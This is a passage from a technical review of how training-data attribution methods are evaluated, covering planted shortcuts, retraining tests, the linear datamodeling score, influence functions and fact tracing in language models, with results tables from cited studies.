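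In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) ran both designs on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For flipped labels, they summed the absolute scores over all test cases and rescaled the area so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the shortcut, they reported how often the top-ranked example carried the mark. For any one test case, their gradient similarity gives the same ranking as the cosine of output gradients, so it is closely related to Grad-Cos. Their own method, DualView, replaces the network's last layer with a support vector machine and splits its output among the training examples.

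| Method | MNIST, flipped labels | MNIST, shortcut | CIFAR-10, flipped labels | CIFAR-10, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions (last layer only) | 0.991 | 0.000 | 0.907 | 0.000 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.030 | 0.977 | – | – |
| Gradient similarity, approximated | 0.108 | 0.947 | 0.276 | 0.500 |
| Representer points | 0.499 | 1.000 | 0.532 | 0.597 |
| DualView | 0.709 | 0.758 | 0.826 | 0.430 |
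| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.030 | 0.500 | 0.030 |

On MNIST, influence functions and gradient similarity rank in opposite order on the two tests, by almost the widest possible margin. Influence functions probably score zero on the shortcut test because the model classifies the marked training images with near certainty, so their loss gradients are tiny. Gradient similarity's 0.030 on the flipped-label test is far below chance. The wrong labels came almost at the end of the list, and reading the same list backwards would score 0.970. This happens because a mislabelled 7 does not resemble other images with its new label, so it gets a low similarity to almost every case. An evaluator who ran only the flipped-label test would reject gradient similarity, even though it is much better at finding the shortcut.

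The CIFAR-10 shortcut scores are less reliable. The mark usually did not change the model's predictions, which left 72 usable cases, compared with 4,000 in the other tests. A score of 0.5 on 72 cases has a 95% interval of about ±0.12. Yolcu and colleagues kept images from other classes that the model assigned to the marked class once the mark was added. They did not describe checking the same images without the mark, so some of the 72 may be mistakes the model would have made anyway.

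In the mixed-dataset design, the evaluator adds a small set of examples from another source and gives them all one label from the main dataset. Bareeva and colleagues added 200 sketches of pandas to Tiny ImageNet, all labelled "basketball". The test cases are new panda sketches that the model also classifies as "basketball", and the score is again the area under the precision-recall curve. The added sketches are almost certainly the cause, because nothing else in the training data would lead a model to that answer. But sketches look so different from photographs that a raw-pixel metric could find them too. A good score is therefore weak evidence for the representation claim. For the causal claim, it shows only that the metric can find a cause that stands out from the rest of the training data.

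quanda's *How to Assess the Quality of Attributions?* sorts metrics into three groups. "Ground truth" metrics compare attribution scores with the effects of retraining, "downstream task evaluators" measure performance on a practical job, and "heuristics" check for properties that a good method ought to have. quanda lists its shortcut and flipped-label benchmarks as downstream tasks. The mixed-dataset benchmark counts as a heuristic, like the randomization test. None of the three counts as ground truth, even though the evaluator planted the answer. The grouping makes sense, because knowing which examples one altered is different from knowing how much each of them contributed.

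### Known origin and measured effect

In *From Behavior to Provenance* (October 2026), Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues measured origin and contribution separately. They worked with a tabular foundation model, a network that trains on many small tables and can then classify rows of a new table when given some labelled rows as input. The training tables can be synthetic, which lets researchers record how they made each one. Bouadi and colleagues generated a fixed set of 5,000 classification tasks and recorded each task's structure and whether it contained missing values, confounding, a shortcut or a shift between the labelled rows and the rows to classify. They trained a small model, NanoTabPFN, on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets, measuring performance by mean ROC-AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

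They then ranked the 5,000 tasks by their estimated contribution to that performance, removed some, and retrained from scratch with the same number of updates. Removing the top 5% according to influence functions lowered the mean ROC-AUC by 0.013. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002, with a standard deviation of 0.004 over four random subsets. Removing the bottom 5% raised it by 0.003. So the ranking identified tasks that mattered, although the effect is small.

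For the shortcut, they measured performance on data with a controlled shortcut and removed only tasks generated with one. Removing the tasks that influence functions ranked highest lowered performance by 0.043, compared with 0.016 for the same number of random shortcut tasks. (The paper's table gives this gap as 0.030, slightly more than the two figures imply.) Both sets contained only shortcut tasks, so the gap must come from differences among those tasks.

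| Method | Extra loss from removing the top 10% instead of a random 10% | Extra loss within shortcut tasks | Frequency of shortcut tasks in the top 5%, relative to the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.008 | 0.030 | 1.60× |
| TracIn | 0.002 | 0.023 | 1.81× |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.10× |
| Representation similarity | −0.005 | −0.002 | 1.00× |

TracIn found more shortcut tasks than influence functions did, but removing the examples it chose did less damage. A test that only counted planted examples would have ranked TracIn higher. But the differences are modest. The gaps of 0.001 and 0.002 in the first column are smaller than the variation between random removals at 5%, so the order of TracIn and TRAK there means little.

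Representation similarity did no better than chance on any of the three measures. This is a reason not to treat similarity as evidence of contribution, but it does not settle the question for cited examples, because the study ranked whole training tasks by their effect on performance across many datasets, while a similarity-based explanation ranks single examples for a single case. Bouadi and colleagues also caution that the effect of removing a task depends on the training procedure and that tasks can substitute for each other.

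The same comparison would work for the skin classifier. An evaluator could retrain it once without the 50 ruler photographs that the metric ranks highest, and once without 50 random ruler photographs. If the model's reliance on rulers drops equally in both cases, the metric can identify ruler photographs but not which of them mattered most.

### A shortcut the user does not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who, unlike the evaluator in these tests, doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis from X-rays of knees, and recognise dog breeds. In each task, they tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They tested saliency maps, training-example rankings from influence functions, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends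 on a concept the user names. They computed the influence rankings on a linear model trained to imitate the network. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87.

When the case contained the mark, the rankings from a model that relied on it differed detectably from those of a normal model, and more of the top-ranked training examples were marked. When the case did not contain the mark, the rankings did not differ significantly. A user could therefore notice the problem only if they chose a marked case, which requires already suspecting the mark.

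This limits the explanations' usefulness more than it shows them to be unfaithful. If a photograph has no ruler, rulers may have played no part in the model's answer, so an explanation without ruler photographs can be correct. The statistical comparison was also coarse, because it used only the share of top-ranked examples in the same class as the case. Two models could have very different top-ranked pictures from the same class and get the same score.

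Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. Participants who saw influence rankings gave both the normal and the defective model a median rating of 3, whether or not they had been warned. Unwarned participants who saw no explanations gave both models a median of 4. The rankings seem to have made people warier of both models without helping them identify the defective one. Only warned participants who used TCAV rejected the defective model, giving it a median of 2.

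Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people can see. For each kind of mark, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained another classifier to tell the two groups apart from a single explanation, and tested it on explanations from models not used in its training. On a dataset of simple shapes, with influential training examples from TracIn as the explanations, it was right 88.7% of the time for a small square and 88.1% for a stripe, where guessing would give 50%. For unmarked images from unrelated classes, it was still right 86.0% and 82.9% of the time, respectively.

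But the detector had learned from 140 models whose status the researchers already knew, all trained to study the same kind of mark. A doctor with one model and no example of the defect is in a much worse position. The result shows that the citations can contain traces of an unsuspected shortcut, and the user study suggests that people will usually miss them.

### Are planted causes easier to find?

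Evaluators tend to plant causes that are easy to test. A planted mark is usually identical in every image, sits in one place and appears in only one class. Natural rulers vary in size, angle and colour, and photographers may use them more often for large lesions, which are also more likely to be malignant. The model may then rely partly on the ruler and partly on the lesion, and the evaluator has no list of altered photographs to score the citations against. A metric that finds pasted rulers could easily fail when the model relies on both.

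There is some evidence that less distinct causes are harder to detect. In Cardozo and colleagues' study, accuracy with influential examples fell to 79.5% on the same dataset when the mark was faint noise spread over the whole image. On a second dataset, though, noise was slightly easier to detect than the square (70.3% against 67.5%). Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency maps located tags much better than they located background blur. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), gradient-based methods did poorly at finding poisoned training texts for a language model because those texts were so similar to the clean ones.

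Evaluators can narrow the gap by varying the ruler's appearance, putting it next to some benign lesions as well, and reporting how precision changes as its link to the label weakens. They can also use marks that are already in the data, such as the coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues studied in skin photographs. These patches are a natural shortcut that an evaluator can locate, remove and paste elsewhere. If a metric selects patched photographs when the patch decides the answer, it has found a cause that nobody planted.

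## Tests that retrain without the cited examples

The most direct test of the causal claim is to remove the cited examples from the training data, train the model again and compare the new model's output on the case with the original's. This test works on ordinary training data, without a planted cause, and measures how much the examples contributed. It takes a lot of computation because every comparison needs at least one new model, and random variation between training runs can hide the effect.

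### Removing one example

Leave-one-out retraining removes a single example $z$. If $f(x; D)$ is the model's output on the case after training on $D$, for instance its probability of "malignant", the effect of $z$ is

$$\text{LOO}(z) = f(x; D) - f(x; D \setminus \{z\})$$

Checking five cited photographs takes five new models. Checking a full ranking of 10,000 training photographs takes 10,000.

The initial parameters and the order of the examples are random, so two training runs on identical data give somewhat different outputs, which those counts leave out. According to quanda's documentation, this noise dominates the results of retraining in practical deep learning. Suppose the skin classifier's probability for one case has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.03$ across runs, and removing a photograph lowers the average by $\delta$. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the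 evaluator needs $8\sigma^2/\delta^2$ runs with the photograph and as many without it. If $\delta$ is 0.002, that is 1,800 runs of each. If $\delta$ is 0.06, which is more typical of removing a group of photographs than one, two runs of each are enough.

Using the same random seed for both runs reduces the noise, but the result then describes only one training run. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) says the effect on a single run may be "noisy and idiosyncratic" and instead estimates the average effect over runs.

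Duplicate training examples cause a problem that more runs can't fix. Suppose the training set has two photographs of the same malignant lesion, taken seconds apart, and few other images that resemble the case.

| Training set | Average probability of "malignant" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0.92 |
| Without photograph A | 0.90 |
| Without photograph B | 0.90 |
| Without both | 0.15 |

Removing either photograph alone changes almost nothing, because the other is enough to produce the same answer. Removing both changes the answer to "benign". The two leave-one-out effects add up to 0.04, while the joint effect is 0.77. An explanation that cited both photographs would be correct about the cause, but a leave-one-out test would count both citations as mistakes. So a small leave-one-out effect is only weak evidence that an example didn't matter, although a large one is good evidence that it did.

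### Removing the top-ranked group

Removing all the top-ranked examples at once helps with both problems. It makes the effect larger relative to the noise, and it usually removes near-duplicates together, since they tend to rank close to each other.

Tailor and colleagues ran this test on two image datasets and one text dataset. They trained a base model and picked test cases that it classified correctly, 100 for each image dataset and 50 for the text dataset. For each case, they removed the top-ranked training examples, retrained from scratch and checked whether the new model got the case wrong. They repeated this with larger groups of removed examples. They also ranked only training examples from the case's own class, because some metrics favour that class anyway.

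Removing 50 malignant photographs makes any classifier slightly less likely to predict "malignant", so a fair comparison requires removing a random group of the same size with the same labels. The figures below are invented.

| Removed before retraining | Answers that changed, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (new random seed only) | 3 |
| 50 random photographs | 4 |
| 50 random photographs with the predicted label | 9 |
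| 50 top-ranked photographs | 18 |

The metric looks more than four times better than chance when compared with the second row, and twice as good when compared with the third. The difference from the third row is 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0 to 18 if the two counts are treated as independent. The random rows take little compute because the same few models are used for every case, while the last row needs a new model for each case. The change in probability is also worth recording, because the prediction for a case near the decision boundary can flip after a tiny change.

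On CIFAR-10, Tailor and colleagues' own methods did best in the removal test. TRAK came very close and beat the other established metrics, including embedding similarity. In their test with planted triggers on the same dataset, embedding similarity ranked 98.5% of the relevant poisoned images in its top 50, while TRAK ranked only 0.9% there, about the same as random choice. Redundancy is a likely reason, since 50 training images shared each trigger. A metric that finds planted examples well may still be poor at choosing which ordinary examples to remove, and vice versa.

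### The linear datamodeling score

Group removal tests only the top of the ranking. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, proposed a test that uses every score, the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw $m$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_m$ of the training set, usually each half its size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output on the case.
3. For each subset, add up the scores that the relevance metric gave to the examples in it. The sum is the metric's prediction of the output.
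4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the $m$ sums and the $m$ outputs, then average over many cases.

Suppose there are four training examples with scores 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and the evaluator trains on four subsets of two.

| Subset | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Observed output | Observed rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.9 | 1 | 2.1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 | 3 |
| {2, 4} | 0.1 | 3 | 1.6 | 2 |
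| {3, 4} | −0.1 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |

The rank differences are 0, −1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 2, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4\,(4^2 - 1)} = 0.8$$

Random scores would give 0.8 or more one time in six, because 4 of the 24 possible orderings of four subsets reach that value.

Park and colleagues say that 100 to 500 models are enough in practice. The benchmarks in *dattri* (2024), a software library for data attribution, use 50. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses 100, or 64 for diffusion models, which generate images. The 95% interval for a single case with a true correlation of zero is about ±0.2 with 100 models and ±0.09 with 500. So about 100 models are usable for comparing metrics averaged over many cases, but too few to judge the explanation of one case unless its score is high. All the cases share the same retrained models, so their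 errors don't average out completely, and a bootstrap interval should resample the subsets as well as the cases. One set of models can also be used to test any number of metrics.

Seed noise limits the LDS a metric can reach. If outputs vary as much between seeds as between subsets, even perfect predictions will correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{1/2} = 0.71$. Averaging three seeds per subset raises this limit to about 0.87. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) averages three seeds for each of 64 subsets, which takes 192 models. An LDS of 0.4 from a study with one seed per subset may therefore reflect a better metric than 0.4 from a study with five. To estimate the limit, an evaluator can train a second model on every subset and correlate the two lists of outputs. The square root of that correlation is roughly the highest LDS possible with one seed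 per subset.

LDS handles the pair of duplicates better than leave-one-out. If the outputs are as in the earlier table, subsets that include photograph A average 0.91, with about half of them also including B. Subsets without A average 0.525, because about half of them have neither photograph. Each photograph's score is therefore 0.385, and the two scores add up to the true joint effect of 0.77. With ten copies the problem returns, because only about one random half in 1,024 leaves out all ten. Subsets of a tenth of the data would leave out all ten about 35% of the time, but a model trained on so little data may behave quite differently from the model being explained.

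### Embedding similarity on LDS

Embedding similarity usually gets a low LDS. Park and colleagues found that it could not make meaningful predictions about retrained models, whether the model was an image classifier on CIFAR-10 or the language model BERT, trained to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested embedding similarity on a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by fine-tuning it on 100 random subsets of each of four instruction datasets and measuring its loss on test examples.

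| Method | Average LDS | FLAN | Alpaca | Tulu | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own last-layer embedding | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.119 |
| General text embedding (GTE-Small) | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.011 | 0.268 |
| Word overlap (TF-IDF) | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.072 | 0.052 | 0.249 |
| TracIn (gradient dot products) | 0.113 | 0.148 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| LoGra (efficient influence functions) | 0.185 | 0.198 | 0.124 | 0.149 | 0.268 |
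| AirRep (trained embedding) | 0.262 | 0.211 | 0.226 | 0.151 | 0.461 |

The two plain embeddings score close to zero on three of the four datasets. On SafeRLHF, which contains safe and unsafe responses, the general text embedding ties with LoGra. The general text embedding's average of 0.077 therefore comes mostly from SafeRLHF.

AirRep is Sun and colleagues' method. They trained GTE-Small to predict which of two training subsets would give a lower loss on a test example, using the results of 10,000 fine-tuning runs. This training alone raised the average from 0.077 to 0.198, and a learned weighting of the examples in each subset raised it to 0.262. So comparing embeddings can predict the effects of training data if the embeddings are trained for that purpose. But AirRep is a separate text encoder and does not use the internal activations of the model it explains. Its high LDS therefore supports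 the causal claim but not the representation claim, much like the scores from untrained networks that beat chance on this test.

Plain embeddings do badly partly because they don't distinguish harmful examples from helpful ones. In the skin classifier with twenty photographs, adding up cosines counts the benign ruler photograph as support for "malignant", just like the nine malignant ones. An easy fix to try is to count the similarity as negative when the training label differs from the predicted one. If that raises the LDS a lot, the improvement comes from the labels, since the embedding hasn't changed.

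### What influence functions approximate

Influence functions are supposed to estimate the leave-one-out effect without retraining. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, checked whether they do. They trained several networks on a tenth of MNIST and deleted one random training example at a time, 20 in all. They then compared the influence estimates of the change in test loss with the actual change under three procedures. Cold-start retraining begins again from the original initial parameters, and warm-start retraining continues from the trained network. The third procedure computes what they call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It also starts from the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, but solves a different problem:

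$$\arg\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\big(f_\theta(x_i), f_{\hat\theta}(x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\,\ell(z;\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta - \hat\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises changes to the network's predictions on the training data, with $D$ measuring how far they move. The second rewards a higher loss on the deleted example $z$, and the third keeps the parameters near where they were. The PBRF describes how this network would change if it had to unlearn $z$ and otherwise stay as it is.

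| Network | Cold-start retraining | Warm-start retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

These are Spearman correlations with the influence estimates. With 20 deletions, a correlation has to exceed about 0.45 to be distinguishable from zero, so the estimates show no detectable relation to retraining from scratch. They match the PBRF closely for two networks and moderately for the others.

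Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch to three differences between the procedures. A network retrained from scratch can settle in a different minimum. The damping term, which makes the Hessian invertible, keeps the influence estimate close to the original parameters. And if the original training stopped early, some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training, not from deleting the example. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the approximate matrix inversion were at least ten times smaller. For logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, all the gaps were small, which fits the close agreement in the twenty-photograph example.

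Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions accurately answer a different question. That question may be the better one for someone who wants to know why one particular network gave an answer, because it keeps the network fixed apart from the effect of $z$. It is the wrong question for a hospital that plans to delete a patient's photographs and retrain. A high correlation with the PBRF also shows only that the calculation is accurate, not that a user reading "this photograph influenced the answer" understands it in that sense. The approximation gets worse for groups of examples, and the linearization error rose sharply as Bae and colleagues removed more of the training data.

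### Errors along the training run

Other attribution methods, including TracIn, follow the training run step by step and don't assume that it reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured where such methods go wrong. For their ground truth, they left an example out of one parameter update, replayed the rest of the run with the same data in the same order, and measured the change in loss. This removes nearly all the seed noise, but it measures the effect of only one use of the example in one run, which is much narrower than leave-one-out.

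The biggest avoidable error came from the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. Existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, but most modern models are trained with AdamW, which carries momentum from step to step and rescales the update for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW and compared both versions against the ground truth.

| Model and data | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
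|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

In the first row, the correction multiplies the correlation by six, but the correlation is still near zero. Most of the remaining error comes from treating each update as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and with the number of steps between the example's use and the end of training.

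For an evaluator, this means matching the formula to the optimizer and learning-rate schedule used in training. Scores are more trustworthy for low learning rates and for examples used late in training. Deng and colleagues also derived an error estimate that needs no retraining, and its correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89. They validated the estimate only on small MNIST networks, and the largest model in the study had about a billion parameters.

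### One training step instead of a new model

Retraining a large language model even once usually takes too much compute. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used the tail-patch test instead of removing the cited examples. Their model had 8 billion parameters and was trained on 160 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single cited passage and measured how much the probability of the target answer rose. They averaged this over the ten top-ranked passages for each question and over all questions, restoring the original model before each step.

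The twenty-photograph classifier gives the harmless mole with a ruler a 0.900 probability of being malignant. One step of gradient descent on a malignant ruler photograph, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises this to 0.904. A step on the benign ruler photograph lowers it to 0.852. Both directions agree with the earlier retraining results. Duplicates don't hide each other's influence in this test, because it doesn't remove either photograph from the training set.

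The test does favour gradient-based metrics. For a small step of size $\eta$ with plain gradient descent, the loss on the case falls by approximately

$$\eta\; g(\text{case})\cdot g(z)$$

which is the gradient dot product times a constant. One would expect the dot product to win, but it did badly when Chang and colleagues ranked all 365 million training passages. Its top passages raised the probability by 0.04% on average, compared with 1.95% for a version of gradient cosine. Without dividing by the gradients' lengths, the ranking often favoured long, irrelevant passages with large gradients. Chang and colleagues thought it somewhat surprising, on theoretical grounds, that dividing by the lengths improved tail-patch scores at all, and they put the improvement down to less noise in the ranking.

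A tail-patch score measures the effect of one more exposure to a passage, which can differ from the effect of the original exposure. If the model learned a fact thoroughly early in training, the passages it learned from may produce almost no gradient by the end, so they score near zero. A training step on an unrelated passage that repeats the answer can also raise the answer's probability. Useful controls are to take a step on random passages and to check whether wrong answers of the same kind also become more likely.

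### When a low score does not count

All of these tests concern the causal claim. Suppose the skin classifier's software shows three photographs under the heading "The model represents these like your photograph." That heading could still be true if removing the three photographs and retraining left the answer unchanged. A low LDS wouldn't contradict it either, because embedding cosines aren't meant to be summed to predict the outputs of retrained models. The relevant evidence for the heading would be the randomization test and neighbour agreement on the model's errors.

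For SafeRLHF, Sun and colleagues also checked whether the top-ranked training example had the same safety label as the test example. The labels matched in 90.6% of cases with GTE-Small, a general text embedding, compared with 87.2% for AirRep and 83.2% for the larger version of LoGra, although AirRep had a much higher LDS than GTE-Small. Someone who wants to show users examples of the same kind could reasonably prefer GTE-Small.

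A low LDS counts against a metric if the heading says "The model gave this answer because of these photographs". Alibi Explain's suggested reading also uses "because", which encourages users to take the explanation that way. But a high LDS is not enough to support that heading. With 10,000 training photographs, each sum in the LDS includes 5,000 scores, and a typical subset contains only two or three of the five displayed photographs. A metric can do well on these sums and still choose the wrong five, so those photographs need a separate removal test.

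## Language models: matching text and influential text

The examples cited to explain a language model's answer are passages from its training text. Unlike a photograph of a mole, a passage can state the answer outright, so a reader can check whether it supports what the model wrote. Worledge and colleagues call supporting passages corroborative. One might expect these passages to have influenced the answer through training. If a model answers that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, it presumably learned that from sentences saying so.

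Early benchmarks for language models relied on this expectation and counted an attribution method as correct when its top passages stated the fact being traced. A keyword search, which doesn't use the model, scored higher than methods designed to trace the model's outputs to its training data. Later experiments also measured how much the passages affected the model's answer. The passages that best supported an answer were often not the ones that affected it most.

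### A keyword search as the baseline

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking passages by the words they share with a query:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \text{IDF}(w)\;\frac{n_w\,(k+1)}{n_w + k\left(1 - b + b\,|d|/L\right)}$$

Here $n_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in passage $d$, $|d|$ is the passage's length, $L$ is the average passage length, and $k$ and $b$ are constants that the user sets. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is high for words that few passages contain and close to zero for common words like "was". Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before, and a match counts for less in a long passage.

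For the query "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", BM25 gives a high score to "Marie, a friend of Curie, was born in Warsaw", which doesn't give Curie's birthplace. It scores "The discoverer of polonium was a native of the Polish capital" at almost zero, even though that passage supports the answer. Like raw-pixel similarity for images, BM25 returns the same passages for every model that gives the same answer.

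Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, compared BM25 with model-based methods at finding the training examples that taught a model a fact. They took Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they express, hid an entity in each, and fine-tuned the language model mT5 to fill the gaps. They kept only questions for which the model's top three guesses were wrong before fine-tuning and its first guess was right afterwards, so the fine-tuning sentences had probably taught it the answers.

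Their main measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting passage, averaged over questions. The MRR is 1 if a supporting passage always comes first and 0.5 if the first one always comes second.

| Method | Real facts, fine-tuned model | Real facts, model before fine-tuning | Invented facts, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (does not use the model) | 0.776 | 0.776 | 0.877 |
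| TracIn (gradients) | 0.486 | 0.624 | 1.000 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.643 | 0.606 | 0.996 |
| TracIn and embeddings added | 0.585 | 0.677 | 1.000 |

BM25 outperformed the model-based methods on real facts even though the setup favoured them. To save computation, Akyürek and colleagues ranked only a limited set of candidates for each question, and this set always included every supporting sentence. Ranking all the sentences could only have lowered the model-based scores, while BM25's score is exact.

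TracIn did better with the model from before fine-tuning. That model had not yet learned the facts, so TracIn's score on it can't come from tracing what the model learned in fine-tuning. Both model-based methods also worked best when they used only the model's lowest layer, which represents individual words. Akyürek and colleagues took this as a sign that much of embedding similarity's success came from matching words.

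The invented facts used 5,000 numbered entities, with each name written in four ways, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The relations between entities were also paraphrased. BM25 still did well, but the model-based methods were almost perfect. The passages now shared fewer words with the questions, and the model could not have learned any of the facts beforehand. When a model has almost learned a fact already, its gradients are small and gradient-based methods have little to detect, a problem called saturation. The experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from removing saturation and how much from reducing word overlap.

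### Supporting an answer and changing it

Chang and colleagues measured support and influence separately on their 8-billion-parameter model, rather than treating support as a stand-in for influence. They used 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located. They measured support by checking whether the top-ranked passages stated the fact. They measured influence with the tail-patch score, which is the rise in the answer's probability after one more training step on a passage.

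Their own method, TrackStar, is a gradient cosine corrected to shrink the gradient components that are large for most examples and those that all the test questions share. They compared it with BM25 and with Gecko, a general text embedding, first on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences and then on all the passages the model had trained on.

| Source and method | MRR for supporting text | Facts with supporting text in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
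|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia: sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | – | 0.52% |
| Wikipedia: BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | 0.41% |
| Wikipedia: Gecko | 0.620 | 79.4% | 0.31% |
| Wikipedia: TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | 0.90% |
| Training text: BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Training text: Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Training text: TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The first row matters most. Even sentences annotated as stating the fact raised the answer's probability less than the passages TrackStar retrieved did, so BM25 would still have a smaller effect than TrackStar if it never retrieved the wrong passages.

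The tail-patch score in the last column favours gradient-based methods and can miss text that the model learned from early in training, so it can't show that the annotated sentences played a small part in the original training. The support columns for the training text are approximate because another language model judged whether a passage stated the fact. A manual check of its judgments found 13% false positives and 11% false negatives.

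The influential passages that don't state the fact are often loosely related to it. The model correctly gives Addis Ababa as the place where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, and TrackStar's top passage is about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist in California. For the country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage lists a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages strengthen general expectations, such as which names go with which countries, and that the model relies on these when it hasn't learned about the particular person.

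Other passages support the answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutchman's native language, the top passage stated that he was born in Amsterdam. Some are irrelevant, such as a passage about a comics podcast that ranked first for a question about the city where Cadillac was founded. Moderately common facts are those whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 training passages. For these, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of an entity's name.

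This looser kind of influence is especially useful for explaining mistakes. Chang and colleagues traced the model's 1,592 wrong answers. For 28.5% of them, they found a passage that supported the answer, often because the answer was also true. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor where the dataset has "comedian". Most of the other passages matched only part of the question or answer. When the model said the French word "Présent" was English, one of the top passages repeated a website notice that an entry was "only available in English". That passage could plausibly have pushed the model towards "English", but a search for supporting text should reject it because it doesn't support the answer.

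The overlap between support and influence, as measured by TrackStar's MRR for supporting text, rose with model size, from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and during training. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states the facts. The rise could also come partly from TrackStar working better on those models, since MRR depends on both the model and the retrieval method. Support and influence still differed widely at 8 billion parameters, where the annotated Wikipedia sentences had little more than half the effect of the text TrackStar retrieved.

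### What makes a test fair

BM25's success at finding supporting text may reflect the benchmarks more than the attribution methods. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) objected that supporting passages in earlier benchmarks share too many words with the questions. They consistently replaced entities in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, for example Microsoft with Google, so that the passages together taught the model a coherent but false fact. They then measured what share of the supporting passages each method ranked in its top 50.

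| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |

BM25 now loses to almost every other method, though it beats the gradient dot product on the largest model. But embedding similarity does as well as gradient cosine there, so beating BM25 doesn't show that a method traces causes. BM25's MRR was still between 0.68 and 0.83, so its first supporting passage usually ranked at or near the top. The passages evidently still shared many words with the questions. The model is also unlikely to have known the false facts before it was taught them, so this benchmark, like the invented entities, changed word overlap and saturation at the same time.

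Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, argued that published results conflict because the benchmarks differ in several ways at once. Their benchmark, CATT, lets them vary one property at a time. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.5-4B, on two tasks, one with invented functions that each return a fixed value and one with invented rules, such as sending stalled vehicles to a queue called Birch. The training documents teach the facts in different words, and none uses the phrasing of the test questions. If $N$ documents teach a fact, the score is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$.

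TRAK scored about 0.9 on the function task with one document per fact, but below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC, an efficient approximation to influence functions, fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods never scored above 0.35 on this task, and none scored above 0.32 on the rules. BM25 did well throughout because every function has a unique name and every rule has its own attribute words. Embedding similarity did badly throughout, unlike in DATE-LM.

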